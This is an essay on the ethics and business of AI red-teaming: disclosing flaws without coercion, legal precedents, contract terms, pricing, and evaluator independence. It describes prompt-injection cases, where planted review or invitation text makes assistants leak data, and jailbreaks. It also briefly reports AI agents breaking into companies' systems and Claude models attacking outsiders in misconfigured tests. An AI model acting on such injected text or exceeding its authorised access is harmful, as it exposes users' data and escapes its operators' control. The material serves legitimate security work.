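The safest approach is for the tester to send the company her full report for free and offer paid work only after publication. She then has no details to withhold, and the company can judge her skill from a real sample. It may still hire a consultancy it already knows, or ignore her altogether, as SpaceXAI ignored Barton-Cooper. Even after sending the report, she has some leverage until she publishes, because the company cares what she will write. An offer made during the embargo can therefore look like a request for payment in return for a kinder article. Waiting until publication is hard if she needs the income, but in the meantime she can approach other companies about work unconnected with the finding.

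Sending the report and the offer together is quicker and more open, and a small company with no security staff may welcome the help. But the company can't tell whether the researcher will still help reproduce the flaw if it declines the offer. Triage staff also rarely have a budget for contracts, so they may forward the email to the legal department, which would delay the fix. The report should say that the researcher sells testing, because that helps the company interpret it, but it shouldn't include a price. If a small company asks for help, she can name two or three competitors as well as herself.

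Some testers would rather withhold the details until the company signs a contract. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't judge what a piece of information is worth until he has seen it, and by then he has it for nothing. A tester who sends a full report therefore gives away what she hoped to sell. She generally has no legal duty to report a flaw, so silence without a threat may be lawful. But a company that can't check her claim has to buy out of fear, as it would if she had invented the flaw, and its users stay exposed during the negotiations. American courts have held in Hobbs Act cases that exploiting an existing fear can be enough for extortion, even if the defendant didn't create it.

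A bounty solves Arrow's problem because the company promises in advance to pay for any finding that proves valid. A tester who wants money for a particular finding should submit it to a bounty program, or sell it to a buyer that tells the developer, instead of setting up a private auction.

Selling protection to deployers before the developer has fixed the flaw is easier to defend than it first seems. Deployers are exposed now and often hear nothing from the developer. If David C is right about prompt injection, a tester who waits for a complete fix may wait forever, but a deployer could cut off its assistant's access to email today.

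Every sales call about an unfixed flaw tells another company that a named model has it, and some of the people on those calls will talk. If the tester has agreed to an embargo, the first call breaks it. She also earns more the longer the developer takes to fix the flaw, which gives her a reason to report it late or vaguely. If deployers need a warning before the fix, she and the developer should agree on one and send it to all of them for free. She can still sell general testing to deployers at any time if she keeps the secret finding out of the pitch.

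### LabMD and Tiversa

The three precedents here for this kind of dispute come from software security and didn't involve AI models. A software company can usually end the pressure by releasing a patch, but an AI developer that can only make an attack less likely may stay under pressure longer. Testers of AI systems therefore have more reason to be careful.

Judge Tjoflat (2018), in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, recounts that the billing manager at LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, had a music-sharing program called LimeWire on a work computer, which exposed a 1,718-page file to other users. The file held personal details of 9,300 people, including social security numbers. Tiversa, a data-security firm, downloaded it in February 2008. From May to July, Tiversa offered LabMD its services, sent a fee schedule, and claimed it had seen people still searching for the file and downloading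 it. LabMD removed LimeWire, refused the offer and told Tiversa to write to its lawyer. Tiversa then stopped contacting LabMD.

In 2009 Tiversa got the file to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer-protection regulator, which had wanted information about companies' data security. Tiversa was in talks about its own sale and didn't want a formal demand addressed to it, so it created The Privacy Institute to receive the demand and hand over the file.

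The FTC's administrative judge dismissed the agency's case against LabMD in 2015 (Chappell, *In the Matter of LabMD Inc*). In a passage that Tjoflat quotes, the judge found that Tiversa's claims about the file spreading "were not true" and were its "usual sales pitch". The FTC's commissioners reversed the dismissal in 2016, holding that LabMD's security was unreasonable and that the exposure was harmful. Two years later, after LabMD had stopped operating, Tjoflat's court threw out the commissioners' order because it didn't direct the company to stop any unfair practice. The court ruled only on whether the order was enforceable.

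The allegations go further than those findings. Justia's *LabMD, Inc v. Tiversa Holding Corp* (2022) summarises a former Tiversa employee's claim that the firm itself had taken the file from LabMD's computer and fabricated evidence of a leak. In *LabMD Inc v. Tiversa Holding Corp* (2022), the Third Circuit viewed the evidence and LabMD's allegations in the light most favourable to LabMD, so its account of events isn't a set of findings. Tiversa's side called the former employee's claims "baseless and unsubstantiated" in a statement reproduced in *FTC passes on presenting a rebuttal witness in FTC v LabMD* (2015). According to a LabMD filing quoted in Dissent's *LabMD files for stay of FTC order* (2016), the FBI raided Tiversa's headquarters in March 2016, though the raid doesn't prove that Tiversa committed a crime.

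LabMD's last defamation claims failed in May 2026. *Tiversa Escapes LabMD's Final Defamation Claims* (Santoni, 2026) reports that a federal magistrate found no proof of "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring the possibility. The claims concerned public statements from 2015 (Mealey's, *Defamation Claims Over Leaked Patient Data File Dismissed On Summary Judgment*, 2026), so the ruling does not affect the finding about the 2008 sales pitch.

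Tiversa's conduct looks bad even without the disputed allegations. LabMD's file really was exposed, so Tiversa had a true and useful warning to give, but it added false urgency to sell a contract.

### Uber's $100,000 "bounty"

In November 2016 Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, got an email from a "John Doughs" who said he had found a major vulnerability. The email looked like those Uber's bug bounty routinely received, according to a New York Times article excerpted in *Inside Uber's $100,000 Payment to a Hacker, and the Fallout* (Dissent, 2018). The FTC's complaint, quoted by LexBlog, describes an attacker who claimed to have compromised Uber's databases and was "demanding a six-figure payout".

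The FTC alleged that the intruders used an access key that an Uber engineer posted on a code-sharing website. They downloaded more than 25 million names and email addresses and 600,000 names with driving-licence numbers. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bounty programme in exchange for an agreement to destroy the data, and disclosed the breach only a year later. The FTC was investigating an earlier breach at the time.

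Uber's chief information security officer, John Flynn, told a Senate committee that the payment was mainly meant to protect customers' data, according to eWeek's *Uber Details Bug Bounty Breach Payout at Senate Hearing*. He also conceded that it was an improper use of the bounty programme (Route Fifty, 2018). Two of the intruders pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiracy to commit extortion. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceedings and concealing a felony.

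If the intruders had reported the exposed key, downloaded nothing and let Uber set the reward, they could have been ordinary bounty hunters. Calling the payment a bounty did not protect them or Sullivan. A tester offered an unusually large payment to keep quiet about a real breach should speak to a lawyer before accepting it.

### St. Jude Medical and the short sellers

The security company MedSec found a way to profit from a flaw without asking the manufacturer for anything. The Star Tribune reports that its researchers believed heart devices made by St. Jude Medical were vulnerable to attack, and took their concerns first to short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. St. Jude got no warning, according to MD+DI's *St. Jude Medical Strikes Back* (2016). On 25 August 2016, the investment firm Muddy Waters published the allegations and announced that it was betting against St. Jude,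 whose shares fell by as much as 10% that day.

St. Jude sued both firms, accusing them of deliberately spreading false information to lower its value, according to Fortune's *Medical Supplier St. Jude Is Suing Short Seller Muddy Waters* (2016). The early evidence favoured St. Jude. University of Michigan researchers concluded that the report was flawed and hadn't proved the vulnerabilities existed (Pressman, 2016, *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*). But the Lincoln Daily News reports that the security firm Bishop Fox found the defendants' statements "by and large, accurate" in a report released alongside their response to the suit. The Food and Drug Administration later issued a recall for many of the devices, according to *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*, a blog post by a member of a team that validated some of the flaws.

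MedSec and Muddy Waters stood to gain from alarm and had no financial reason to wait for a fix, and patients couldn't take out their pacemakers in the meantime. MedSec's defenders can argue that a manufacturer that might ignore a private report can't ignore a falling share price. Muddy Waters was also open about its position, which let investors protect themselves against the conflict of interest, but patients with vulnerable devices needed the manufacturer to hear first.

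### "No More Free Bugs"

At a security conference in Vancouver in March 2009, the researchers Charlie Miller, Dino Dai Zovi and Alexander Sotirov launched a campaign called "No More Free Bugs". They argued that flaws had a market value and that software companies paid employees and consultants to find them, while outsiders who gave them away worked for nothing and took legal risks. Miller had just won a hacking contest there with a flaw in Apple's Safari browser that he had known about for roughly a year.

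That year also provides the best argument against the campaign. Apple may have deserved to pay, but Safari's users were exposed in the meantime. Unrequested work also doesn't create a debt, just as someone who cleans a stranger's windows while she is out can't send her a bill. And if finders sell each flaw to the highest bidder, that bidder will sometimes be a criminal.

Bounties have since settled much of this argument for ordinary software, but it continues for AI because few developers pay for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that Anthropic itself has warned that a malicious researcher may prefer the black market if there are no well-paid legitimate channels. The campaign was right that companies should pay, and researchers are free to stop looking for flaws in the products of those that don't. But a company's refusal to pay is a poor reason not to report a dangerous flaw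 that has already been found.

Many unsolicited requests for money concern trivial flaws. Security teams call these requests "beg bounties". For example, a stranger runs an automated scanner, finds a missing email setting, and asks for a reward. A tester who asks for payment from a company that has no bounty program will look like one of these people, so she should send the complete report, ask at most once whether the company pays rewards, and accept the answer.

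### Publicity as marketing

A published finding can attract customers more cheaply than advertising, which is fine if the finding is accurate. But the prospect of winning customers also tempts the publisher to exaggerate. To exaggerate its finding, Tiversa only had to claim that others were downloading the file. The AI equivalent might be calling a jailbreak "universal" after trying three requests, or implying that criminals are using it when nobody has checked.

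The timing of a disclosure is harder to judge from outside. A start-up may publish on the day of a rival's launch, or just before its own funding round, and claim that users needed to know. Readers can check whether the date matches the end of an embargo or the release of a fix. If it matches only a commercial event like a launch or funding round, they should also be more suspicious of the severity rating.

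A tester's interests can also be hard to see when her finding appears in someone else's research. Tjoflat notes that Tiversa was a "research partner" for a Dartmouth professor's 2009 article on data security in health care. Tiversa searched for files for him to analyse and gave him LabMD's file. Such research can be sound, but readers need to know when the firm that supplied the evidence also sells the remedy. A tester's article should name what she sells, any affected company she has pitched to, and any investment that would gain from the news.

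### Two emails about one finding

Suppose Lind Testing, a two-person firm, finds that text planted in a hotel review can make a travel company's assistant reveal another customer's itinerary. Everything in these emails is invented.

The coercive version:

> **To:** Chief executive, Fernhill Travel
>
> **Subject:** URGENT: critical flaw exposing your customers
>
> We have discovered a critical vulnerability in your booking assistant that puts all your customers at risk. Hackers are already looking for flaws like this.
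>
> I can't share details by email, but we can take your team through the problem and fix it under the attached agreement ($18,000).
>
> I'm speaking about travel chatbots at a conference on 14 May and would much rather present Fernhill as a success story. Could you confirm by Friday?

The acceptable version:

> **To:** Security team, Fernhill Travel
>
> **Subject:** Text in a hotel review can make your assistant reveal an itinerary
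>
> Text planted in a hotel review made your assistant show one account's itinerary to another in 9 of 30 trials. Both accounts were ours. It happened in none of 30 trials without the text. The attached report has the steps and logs, and we'll send the password separately. We have no evidence that anyone else has used this.
>
> Turning off review summaries stopped it in our tests and may help while you work on a fix.
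>
> We plan to publish a general account in ninety days, without the wording of the attack, and are happy to discuss the date. We'll answer your engineers' questions for free.
>
> Our firm sells AI testing. We aren't offering or seeking work in this email, and nothing here depends on payment.

| | Coercive email | Acceptable email |
|---|---|---|
| Details | The company must pay to learn what is wrong | The company can start on a fix today |
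| Danger | "All your customers" and the unnamed hackers have no evidence behind them | Gives the number of trials and admits there is no sign of misuse |
| Deadline | Friday, for signing a contract | Ninety days, for fixing the flaw |
| Publication | Fernhill's treatment in the talk seems to depend on its answer | The plan is the same whatever Fernhill does about hiring |
| Recipient | Someone who can approve a payment | People who can fix the assistant |

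The first email contains no outright threat, and its sender may think the conference line is friendly. But a price, a deadline and a possible harm to Fernhill's reputation all appear within three short paragraphs. Whether the email amounts to extortion would depend on what a court concluded about the sender's intent, and that risk is worth avoiding.

### Keeping the report and the offer apart

1. Before contacting the company, write down the finding, its severity and the publication plan, and save a dated copy. If the company later refuses an offer, the copy will show whether the article changed.
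2. Send the complete report to the security team, free of charge, from the person who did the testing. Disclose what the firm sells in one sentence, without prices, brochures or a link to book a call.
3. Keep sales staff away from the company until the finding is public, and don't tell them about it. Nobody should earn commission from a customer whose flaw they helped to report. A tester who works alone can ask CERT/CC or a university colleague to handle the report, or at least keep the two subjects in separate email threads.
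4. Answer questions about the report for free. If the company asks about paid work during the embargo, reply that the publication plan won't change, and suggest waiting. If it can't wait, get its request in writing, from someone with authority to buy.
5. Make any offer after publication, in a new email to whoever buys testing. It can link to the published article like any other work sample, but it shouldn't mention unpublished findings or hint that there are more.
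6. Follow up once at most, and take silence as a refusal. If another flaw turns up later, report that one for free too.

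## Turning red-team research into paid testing work

The scheduling firm wrote to the student first, so she didn't have to make the initial approach, which is the hardest part of selling, but she still has to work out what to sell. Her article is about one sentence in a calendar invitation, while the firm wants to know whether it can safely let an assistant read its customers' mail and change their plans. Answering that takes weeks, and the firm may need a new answer whenever the model used in its product changes.

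### What developers, deployers and governments buy

Developers mostly buy tests of a model before releasing it. OpenAI was already using outside experts in early 2022 to test its image generator, DALL·E 2. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, describes three uses for outsiders. They can check whether the developer's own tests were sound, attack the model with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks, for instance in biological weapons. A tester should ask early which of these the developer wants. Checking a developer's tests can mean weeks of reading documents, and skilled jailbreakers may be bad at it. A small firm's best chance is probably to offer rare expertise, since developers can hire it when they need it instead of keeping a permanent team for every kind of risk.

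Deployers want tests of their own products, repeated after each big change. They also buy software that runs tests automatically, and filters that block attacks on the live product. Anaconda, a software company, offers one AI that writes attacks, another that grades the results, and filters for whatever the tests miss. In its advertising, Anaconda tells companies that their last security test "tested a threat model that no longer exists". This is a sales pitch, but a yearly test is a poor fit for a product whose underlying model changes every few months.

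Governments do some of this testing themselves. America's CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute have red-teamed OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and looked for security flaws in its products, under arrangements that OpenAI calls voluntary. A developer that gets testing from a government may buy less of it elsewhere. Other agencies pay for outside help. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for technical help with AI safety, in six lots worth about €9 million in total.

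The table gives the usual pattern, though a small company may have one person doing all the jobs in the third column.

| Buyer | What it usually buys | Who tends to hold the budget | What proof it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Testing before release, expert review | The head of safeguards or security | Published research, subject experts, secure handling of unreleased models |
| Deployer | Tests of one product, retests, software tools, filters | The product's owner or the head of security | A sample report, references, insurance |
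| Government | Specialist evaluations, security services | A programme office, through a procurement team | A formal bid, past contracts, sometimes security clearance |

### Why a deployer may be the better customer

Testers should report weaknesses in a developer's model for free, but they will probably find more paid work with companies that build products on these models. After a report, the developer has the finding, its own engineers to fix the problem and perhaps a bounty programme that sets the price. There are also only a few such developers, while thousands of companies use their models in products, and most of those companies employ nobody who has ever tested for prompt injection.

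The security vendors NeuralTrust and SPLX published weaknesses they had found in GPT-5 soon after OpenAI released it in August 2025. SecurityWeek reports that SPLX's results suggested the raw model was "nearly unusable". OpenAI was unlikely to pay for that assessment, but a bank about to offer GPT-5 to its customers might pay a vendor for another one. The security company Zscaler bought SPLX that November, though no public evidence links the purchase to the GPT-5 work.

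Before a deployer will care about a finding about a model, the student has to explain what it means for the deployer's business. The scheduling firm worries about a stranger cancelling a surgeon's appointments, but has no reason to worry that someone can talk the model into describing a petrol bomb. Before the first meeting, the student should work out which of the firm's customers could lose something, and what.

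The student needs more than one finding to sell testing as a service. A finding shows that one thing failed, but a paying customer also wants to know what didn't fail, how hard the tester tried, and whether the results will hold next month. To answer these questions, she needs a set of tests that plant text in invitations, emails and shared documents, with a control for each. She also needs a scoring rule, a standard report and someone who can take over if she falls ill. A good check is whether a colleague could rerun the tests after an update and get results that the firm could compare with hers. If not, the firm is hiring her for her personal skill, which can earn her a good living but is hard to pass on to an employee.

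### How research groups found customers

Gray Swan and Haize Labs both grew out of research on automated jailbreaking. In July 2023 Andy Zou, Zico Kolter, Matt Fredrikson and colleagues published an automated attack that worked on several companies' models. Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson later founded Gray Swan, which runs public contests to break models and sells automated tests and a protective filter. Haize Labs published a faster version of the same attack in March 2024. Its earliest documented work for a developer seems to be on OpenAI's o1, which came out in preview that September. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Red Teaming o1 Part 1/2* features Haize Labs staff as members of the model's red team. Both firms had tested Anthropic's classifiers by early 2025, and those tests were among Gray Swan's early work. Being on a red team doesn't prove that anyone was paid.

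There is better evidence that Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, has been paid for testing. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired the company to test how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud, and to recommend defences. As Pattern Labs, it had published a scale for how hard a software flaw is to find and exploit. OpenAI's April 2025 safety documentation for its o3 and o4-mini models is an early record of Irregular's testing. Irregular also ran the misconfigured evaluations in which Claude models attacked outsiders, so having well-known clients doesn't guarantee that a testing company isolates its evaluations carefully.

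FAR.AI, Gleave's non-profit, grew out of academic research. Its staff became known in 2022 and 2023 for finding ways to beat a superhuman Go program. More recently, *STACK*, by McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, studied the layered safeguards that developers put around their models. The researchers built an open-source set of safeguards and attacked it, which is a good way for a newcomer to show relevant skill without breaking anyone's product. The co-authors' affiliations include FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute, which shows how closely researchers and government testers work together. In August 2025, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 named FAR.AI as an outside tester. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that Gleave also has many personal contacts at other developers, and those may matter as much as the papers.

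Promptfoo instead began in 2023 as a free, open-source tool for testing applications built on language models. Its founder, Ian Webster, wrote it while working on AI products at Discord, so its first documented user was his own team. According to KultureGeek's *OpenAI s'allie à d'anciens cyber-agents du DOGE pour renforcer sa sécurité*, OpenAI has since bought the company to strengthen the security of its AI agents. A software company is easier to sell than a consultancy because the software still works after the founders leave.

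Older kinds of firm, such as consultancies, can also get this work. ControlPlane's *OpenAI*, a case study on the consultancy's own website, describes red-teaming OpenAI's GPT-4o, Operator, o3-mini and Deep Research. Developers have a reason to rehire the same testers for each new release.

These histories give the order in which research and customers came, but rarely show that one led to the other. Hacktron's comes closest. On 25 July 2026, Hacktron broke into OpenAI, reaching employees' ChatGPT accounts and the company's internal code. In *Hacking OpenAI*, published on 13 September, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) explain that they proved their access by opening a proposed code change, to avoid reading anything sensitive. OpenAI announced a partnership with Hacktron on 6 November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026).

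Hacktron's chief executive, Zhang, writes in *Partnering with OpenAI* that the partnership "follows our work in OpenAI's security bug bounty program". This is the company's own account, and "follows" doesn't necessarily mean that the bounty work led to the partnership, but it's reasonable to think it helped. The new work concentrates on OpenAI's connections with other companies' services, close to the weakness Hacktron had found. Zhang mentions wider access to OpenAI's models but no fee. If there is a fee, the $6,500 bounty was probably the least valuable thing Hacktron gained from the events of July.

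### Cathedral Systems and OpenAI

Cathedral is a cybersecurity start-up whose founders used to work at DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. In early October 2026, it told Anthropic through the company's bounty programme that its AI agents had got into some of Anthropic's internal systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that the agents got in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours, after people had tried for several days and failed. The Washington Post reported the break-in on 26 October, according to 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*. On 2 November, OpenAI announced that Cathedral would join its next security sprint, a period when staff focus on finding and fixing flaws.

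Cathedral's researchers will work alongside OpenAI's teams, using OpenAI's models to attack its defences. They are joining an internal effort that involved a quarter of OpenAI's product engineers in the previous sprint, The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence* reports. Those engineers used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to reproduce flaws and prepare fixes. "Partnering" may mean a paid contract, free access to models or both, so this may not be a sale.

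No source says that breaking into Anthropic won Cathedral the work at Anthropic's biggest rival. Cathedral also had many other advantages that a doctoral student who copies the break-in won't have. It had raised $160 million and had recently signed cybersecurity contracts with three federal agencies, according to Inc. Russia, which relays the Post's reporting. Its board includes the investor Marc Andreessen.

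She might also get a complaint, as Cathedral did from Anthropic. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems, and of exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company, reviewed the findings and called them serious, so the work was evidently good. But a cautious buyer will ask Cathedral for complete logs, because Anthropic said it didn't get them. Hacktron made a single harmless code change, which is much easier to explain to a customer's lawyer.

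All these firms survived long enough for someone to write about them. Researchers who published a good jailbreak, pitched to thirty companies and went back to their old jobs would leave almost no record. Counting only the survivors will therefore lead people to overestimate how often publishing leads to paid work, and nobody knows by how much.

### From the first meeting to a renewal

In the first meeting, the student should mostly ask questions, such as what the assistant has access to, which failure would make a customer leave, and what the firm will decide differently after the test. If nobody can answer the last question, the firm is curious but unlikely to buy. The product manager who liked her article may have no budget, so she should ask who approves the contract and try to get that person into the second meeting.

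A serious buyer will want proof before signing, so the student can bring a redacted sample report and the name of someone at the developer who will confirm that her finding was real. She will probably have to fill in a security questionnaire about how she stores data. The Frontier Model Forum expects outside assessors to show that they can handle privileged access before they receive it. For a two-person firm, that means encrypted laptops, separate accounts for each client and a written plan for a lost or stolen laptop. She should also ask her university about its rules on outside work and who owns what she builds.

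The next step is a pilot, a small first job with a fixed price and an end date. Four weeks is a sensible length. The testers can spend the first week getting access, checking that the environment is isolated and running plain requests as a baseline. They test in the second and third weeks, then write up the results and go through them with the engineers in the fourth. They report anything urgent the day they find it.

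The firm will renew if the pilot changed something, such as a launch date or the assistant's permissions. The student should therefore ask in the third week what product changes are planned for the next six months. A retest tied to the next model update is easier to sell than "ongoing support" because the firm can see what it is for. She should also ask how quickly the firm pays. Many large companies take sixty days or more, and a start-up can run out of cash while it waits, even if it has plenty of orders.

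### The terms that matter in the contract

**Authority and scope.** The contract should list the systems, accounts, dates and kinds of attack it covers, and give a phone number for stopping the test. Someone with the power to authorise the test should sign it. If the test involves systems run by the company that hosts the scheduling firm's calendars or by the developer that runs the model, the firm has to get their written permission first.

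**Model access.** The testers need to know which version they are testing and which safeguards are on, and they need warning before either changes. Otherwise, a routine update in the second week can invalidate comparisons between test results. Clients can save time by sharing their list of known weaknesses, so they don't pay testers $1,200 a day to rediscover them. The contract should also specify who pays for model usage.

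The client will own the results and can fairly ask the testers to encrypt the logs and delete them by a set date. The testers should keep ownership of their general methods and test sets, because a start-up that signs those away in its first contract gives up the basis of its business for a single pilot fee.

**Liability.** A tester can break things, and a small testing firm can't cover a large client's losses. The two sides usually compromise by capping the tester's liability at her fee or her insurance limit, except for deliberate wrongdoing, and having the client cover claims that arise from work it authorised. She should read her policy's exclusions, because some insurers won't cover hacking even when the client has permitted it.

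**Retesting.** The price can reasonably include one retest within sixty days of the report. Without a deadline and a limit on the days of work, a promise to check fixes can turn into a year of free work.

**Publication and other companies' models.** The client may want its name kept out of everything, and the tester can usually agree while keeping the right to publish a general account later. She should be much less flexible about reporting flaws in other companies' models. Suppose she finds that the scheduling firm's problem is really in the developer's model and affects a hundred other products. A standard NDA with the scheduling firm could stop her from telling the developer. This clause would prevent that:

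> If the tester finds a flaw in another company's model or service, she may report it to that company, and to any other company whose product it affects, two working days after telling the client. She will leave out the client's name, data and settings unless the client agrees in writing.

The client might object that a report could lead attackers to its product. The client can use the two days to switch something off, and an attacker learns little about the client from a report that doesn't name it.

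### Pricing a four-week pilot

Suppose two testers work for 20 days each, with a specialist to review the results. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 2 × 20 days × $1,200 | $48,000 |
| Expert review | Fixed fee | $10,000 |
| Compute | Model usage and servers | $5,000 |
| Total cost | | $63,000 |
| Price with a 30% margin | $63,000 ÷ 0.70 | $90,000 |

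A margin is a share of the price, so a 30% margin means dividing the cost by 0.70. Adding 30% to the cost would give a price of only $81,900 and a margin of 23%.

The $1,200 is the firm's cost per billable day for one tester. A tester who costs $158,400 a year, including taxes and equipment, and works 220 days might spend 60% of them, or 132 days, on paid projects. Dividing the annual cost by 132 gives $1,200 per day.

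The firm also has to pay for sales work out of the $27,000 margin. If each proposal takes five days of a tester's time and one in three succeeds, each sale takes 15 days of work, which costs $18,000. That leaves $9,000 for lawyers, insurance and profit. If the project then overruns by a week, the two testers cost another $12,000 and the firm loses money.

Most public prices for comparison come from prizes. In August 2025 OpenAI offered a $500,000 prize pool for new weaknesses in two open-weight models, enough to fund five of these pilots with money left over. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, points out that the challenge rewarded only novel problems, without making clear which problems were already known or whether anyone had addressed them. A contract can instead pay someone to check the known problems one by one, which is dull but often what a deployer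 needs.

The pilot costs about $281 an hour for 320 hours of testing, while entrants in Anthropic's February 2025 challenge averaged about $15 an hour. The higher rate pays for a result even when testers break nothing, and for testers who have to answer questions afterwards. The lots in the European Commission's tender average about €1.5 million each, though they are much bigger jobs than a month's testing. A large developer's needs are on that scale too. An OpenAI spokesperson told SC Media that internal and external red-teaming of GPT-5 took about 5,000 hours, which would cost $1.4 million at the pilot's rate.

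The compute budget is the hardest figure to estimate. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that Max Justicz, a start-up founder who looks for software flaws as a hobby, spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and model usage and found several exploits. A pilot that runs thousands of long agent tasks could cost that much in a weekend, so it makes sense to cap usage and charge the client for anything above the cap.

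### How a testing business fails

The most common risk is depending on one large customer. Two testers with 132 billable days each can run about six pilots a year, for $540,000. If four of those pilots come from one developer and it leaves, revenue falls to $180,000, while the testers alone cost $316,800. This risk is hard to avoid for anyone who sells only to frontier developers, because there are so few of them. Even the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the buyers, says the field still needs a sustainable way to fund outside assessments.

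The customer may also learn to do the work itself. OpenAI has built GPT-Red, a model that attacks its other models while they learn to resist attacks. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that it concentrates on prompt injection, and that its training scenarios include reading emails and calendar apps. GPT-Red therefore does the kind of testing the student specialises in, and OpenAI's researchers say it has found kinds of attack they hadn't seen before.

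OpenAI remained interested in outside testers after GPT-Red, and announced its work with Cathedral and Hacktron less than four months later. But those firms are testing OpenAI's company systems and its links to other services, where GPT-Red is less of a substitute because it was trained mainly on prompt injection. A start-up that sells prompt-injection tests would probably do better selling to deployers, since few of them could build a similar model, although the developer may sell them one.

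Findings also go out of date, so a technique that impressed a customer in spring may fail in an autumn demonstration. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked it against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, according to the company's safety overview. This hurts a firm that relies on one famous jailbreak but helps one that sells retests, because a new model can have new weaknesses as well as fixes. At least three groups claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 despite its 5,000 hours of red-teaming.

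Automated testing lowers the price of the testing work that remains. Justicz gave a model some code in which he had once found a flaw, asked it to find one at least as bad, and had a severe vulnerability two hours later. If similar tools cut the pilot from 40 tester-days to 16 while doubling its compute to $10,000, the cost would fall to $39,200 and the price, at the same margin, to $56,000. The firm would earn $16,800 on each job instead of $27,000. Its two testers could then handle 16 pilots a year, but the firm would need to find 16 customers.

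The expert's $10,000 stays the same in that calculation because someone who knows the subject still has to check the automated graders. A small firm may do better to build its business around the expert than around its attack software, which a competitor can imitate and a developer can give away.

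## Staying independent of paying customers

The scheduling firm is now paying $90,000 for the student's opinion of its product. She and her colleague can truthfully report everything they find and still give readers too favourable an impression, because the firm controls much of what they can find.

### How payment changes honest results

The firm chooses the scope. It might reasonably leave out its phone app because engineers are rewriting it, but customers will keep using the old app for months.

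The customer also sets the testing budget. Suppose a planted sentence makes the assistant leak private data once in every 200 attempts. Testers who run 600 trials have a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak. If the customer pays for only 100 trials, the chance falls to 39%, and an honest report will probably mention no leaks.

Well-known evaluators face the same limits. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two staff members of the evaluator METR and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI's offices, initially for two days and eventually for six. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

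When the client reads the draft, it might ask the testers to change "serious" to "notable" and to cut a paragraph about a flaw it fixed last week. Each request may be reasonable, but clients rarely ask for harsher wording, so even testers who refuse half the requests end up with a milder report.

Finally, the client decides whether to hire a tester again. If clients tend to rehire the gentler testers, ratings across the market will become more lenient even if no tester changes a rating.

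### An experiment on who pays auditors

The best evidence comes from pollution control. In 2013 the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published a two-year field experiment on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians also repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

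Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment rule alone. The old auditors also often reported false readings, which is worse than accepting a narrow scope. But AI testers may be harder to keep honest in one respect, because experts can disagree about whether a flaw is "serious", whereas a technician can check a chimney reading by measuring again.

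An article in Tech Policy Press proposes a similar central pool for AI. Frontier developers would pay into it to fund assessments, and the Frontier Model Forum would help start it. Testers would then depend less on any one client. However, the Forum represents the developers, so someone else should choose the testers.

### What the AEF-1 standard requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, has written a standard called AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write the standard, has published an account of how it applies each part.

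Evaluators need enough access and resources to support their conclusions. SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety filters so it can measure what someone could do after defeating the filters. If its access was inadequate, SecureBio says so in its public report.

Section 2.2 bars the developer from having "organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose relevant conflicts of interest. Evaluators can still take money. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others. It discloses which companies pay and never accepts payment that depends on the results.

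SecureBio chooses its methods and writes its own public reports. Developers see a draft and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove a result for being unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

**Disclosure of vulnerabilities.** Under Requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy. Such a policy doesn't guarantee that a particular finding will become public. Transluce's policy, for example, has an NDA exception.

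Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard is full of loopholes. The standard's checklist covers whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they left last month or are negotiating a job there. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Section 2.2 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but not the developer's competitors, although AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's shareholding.

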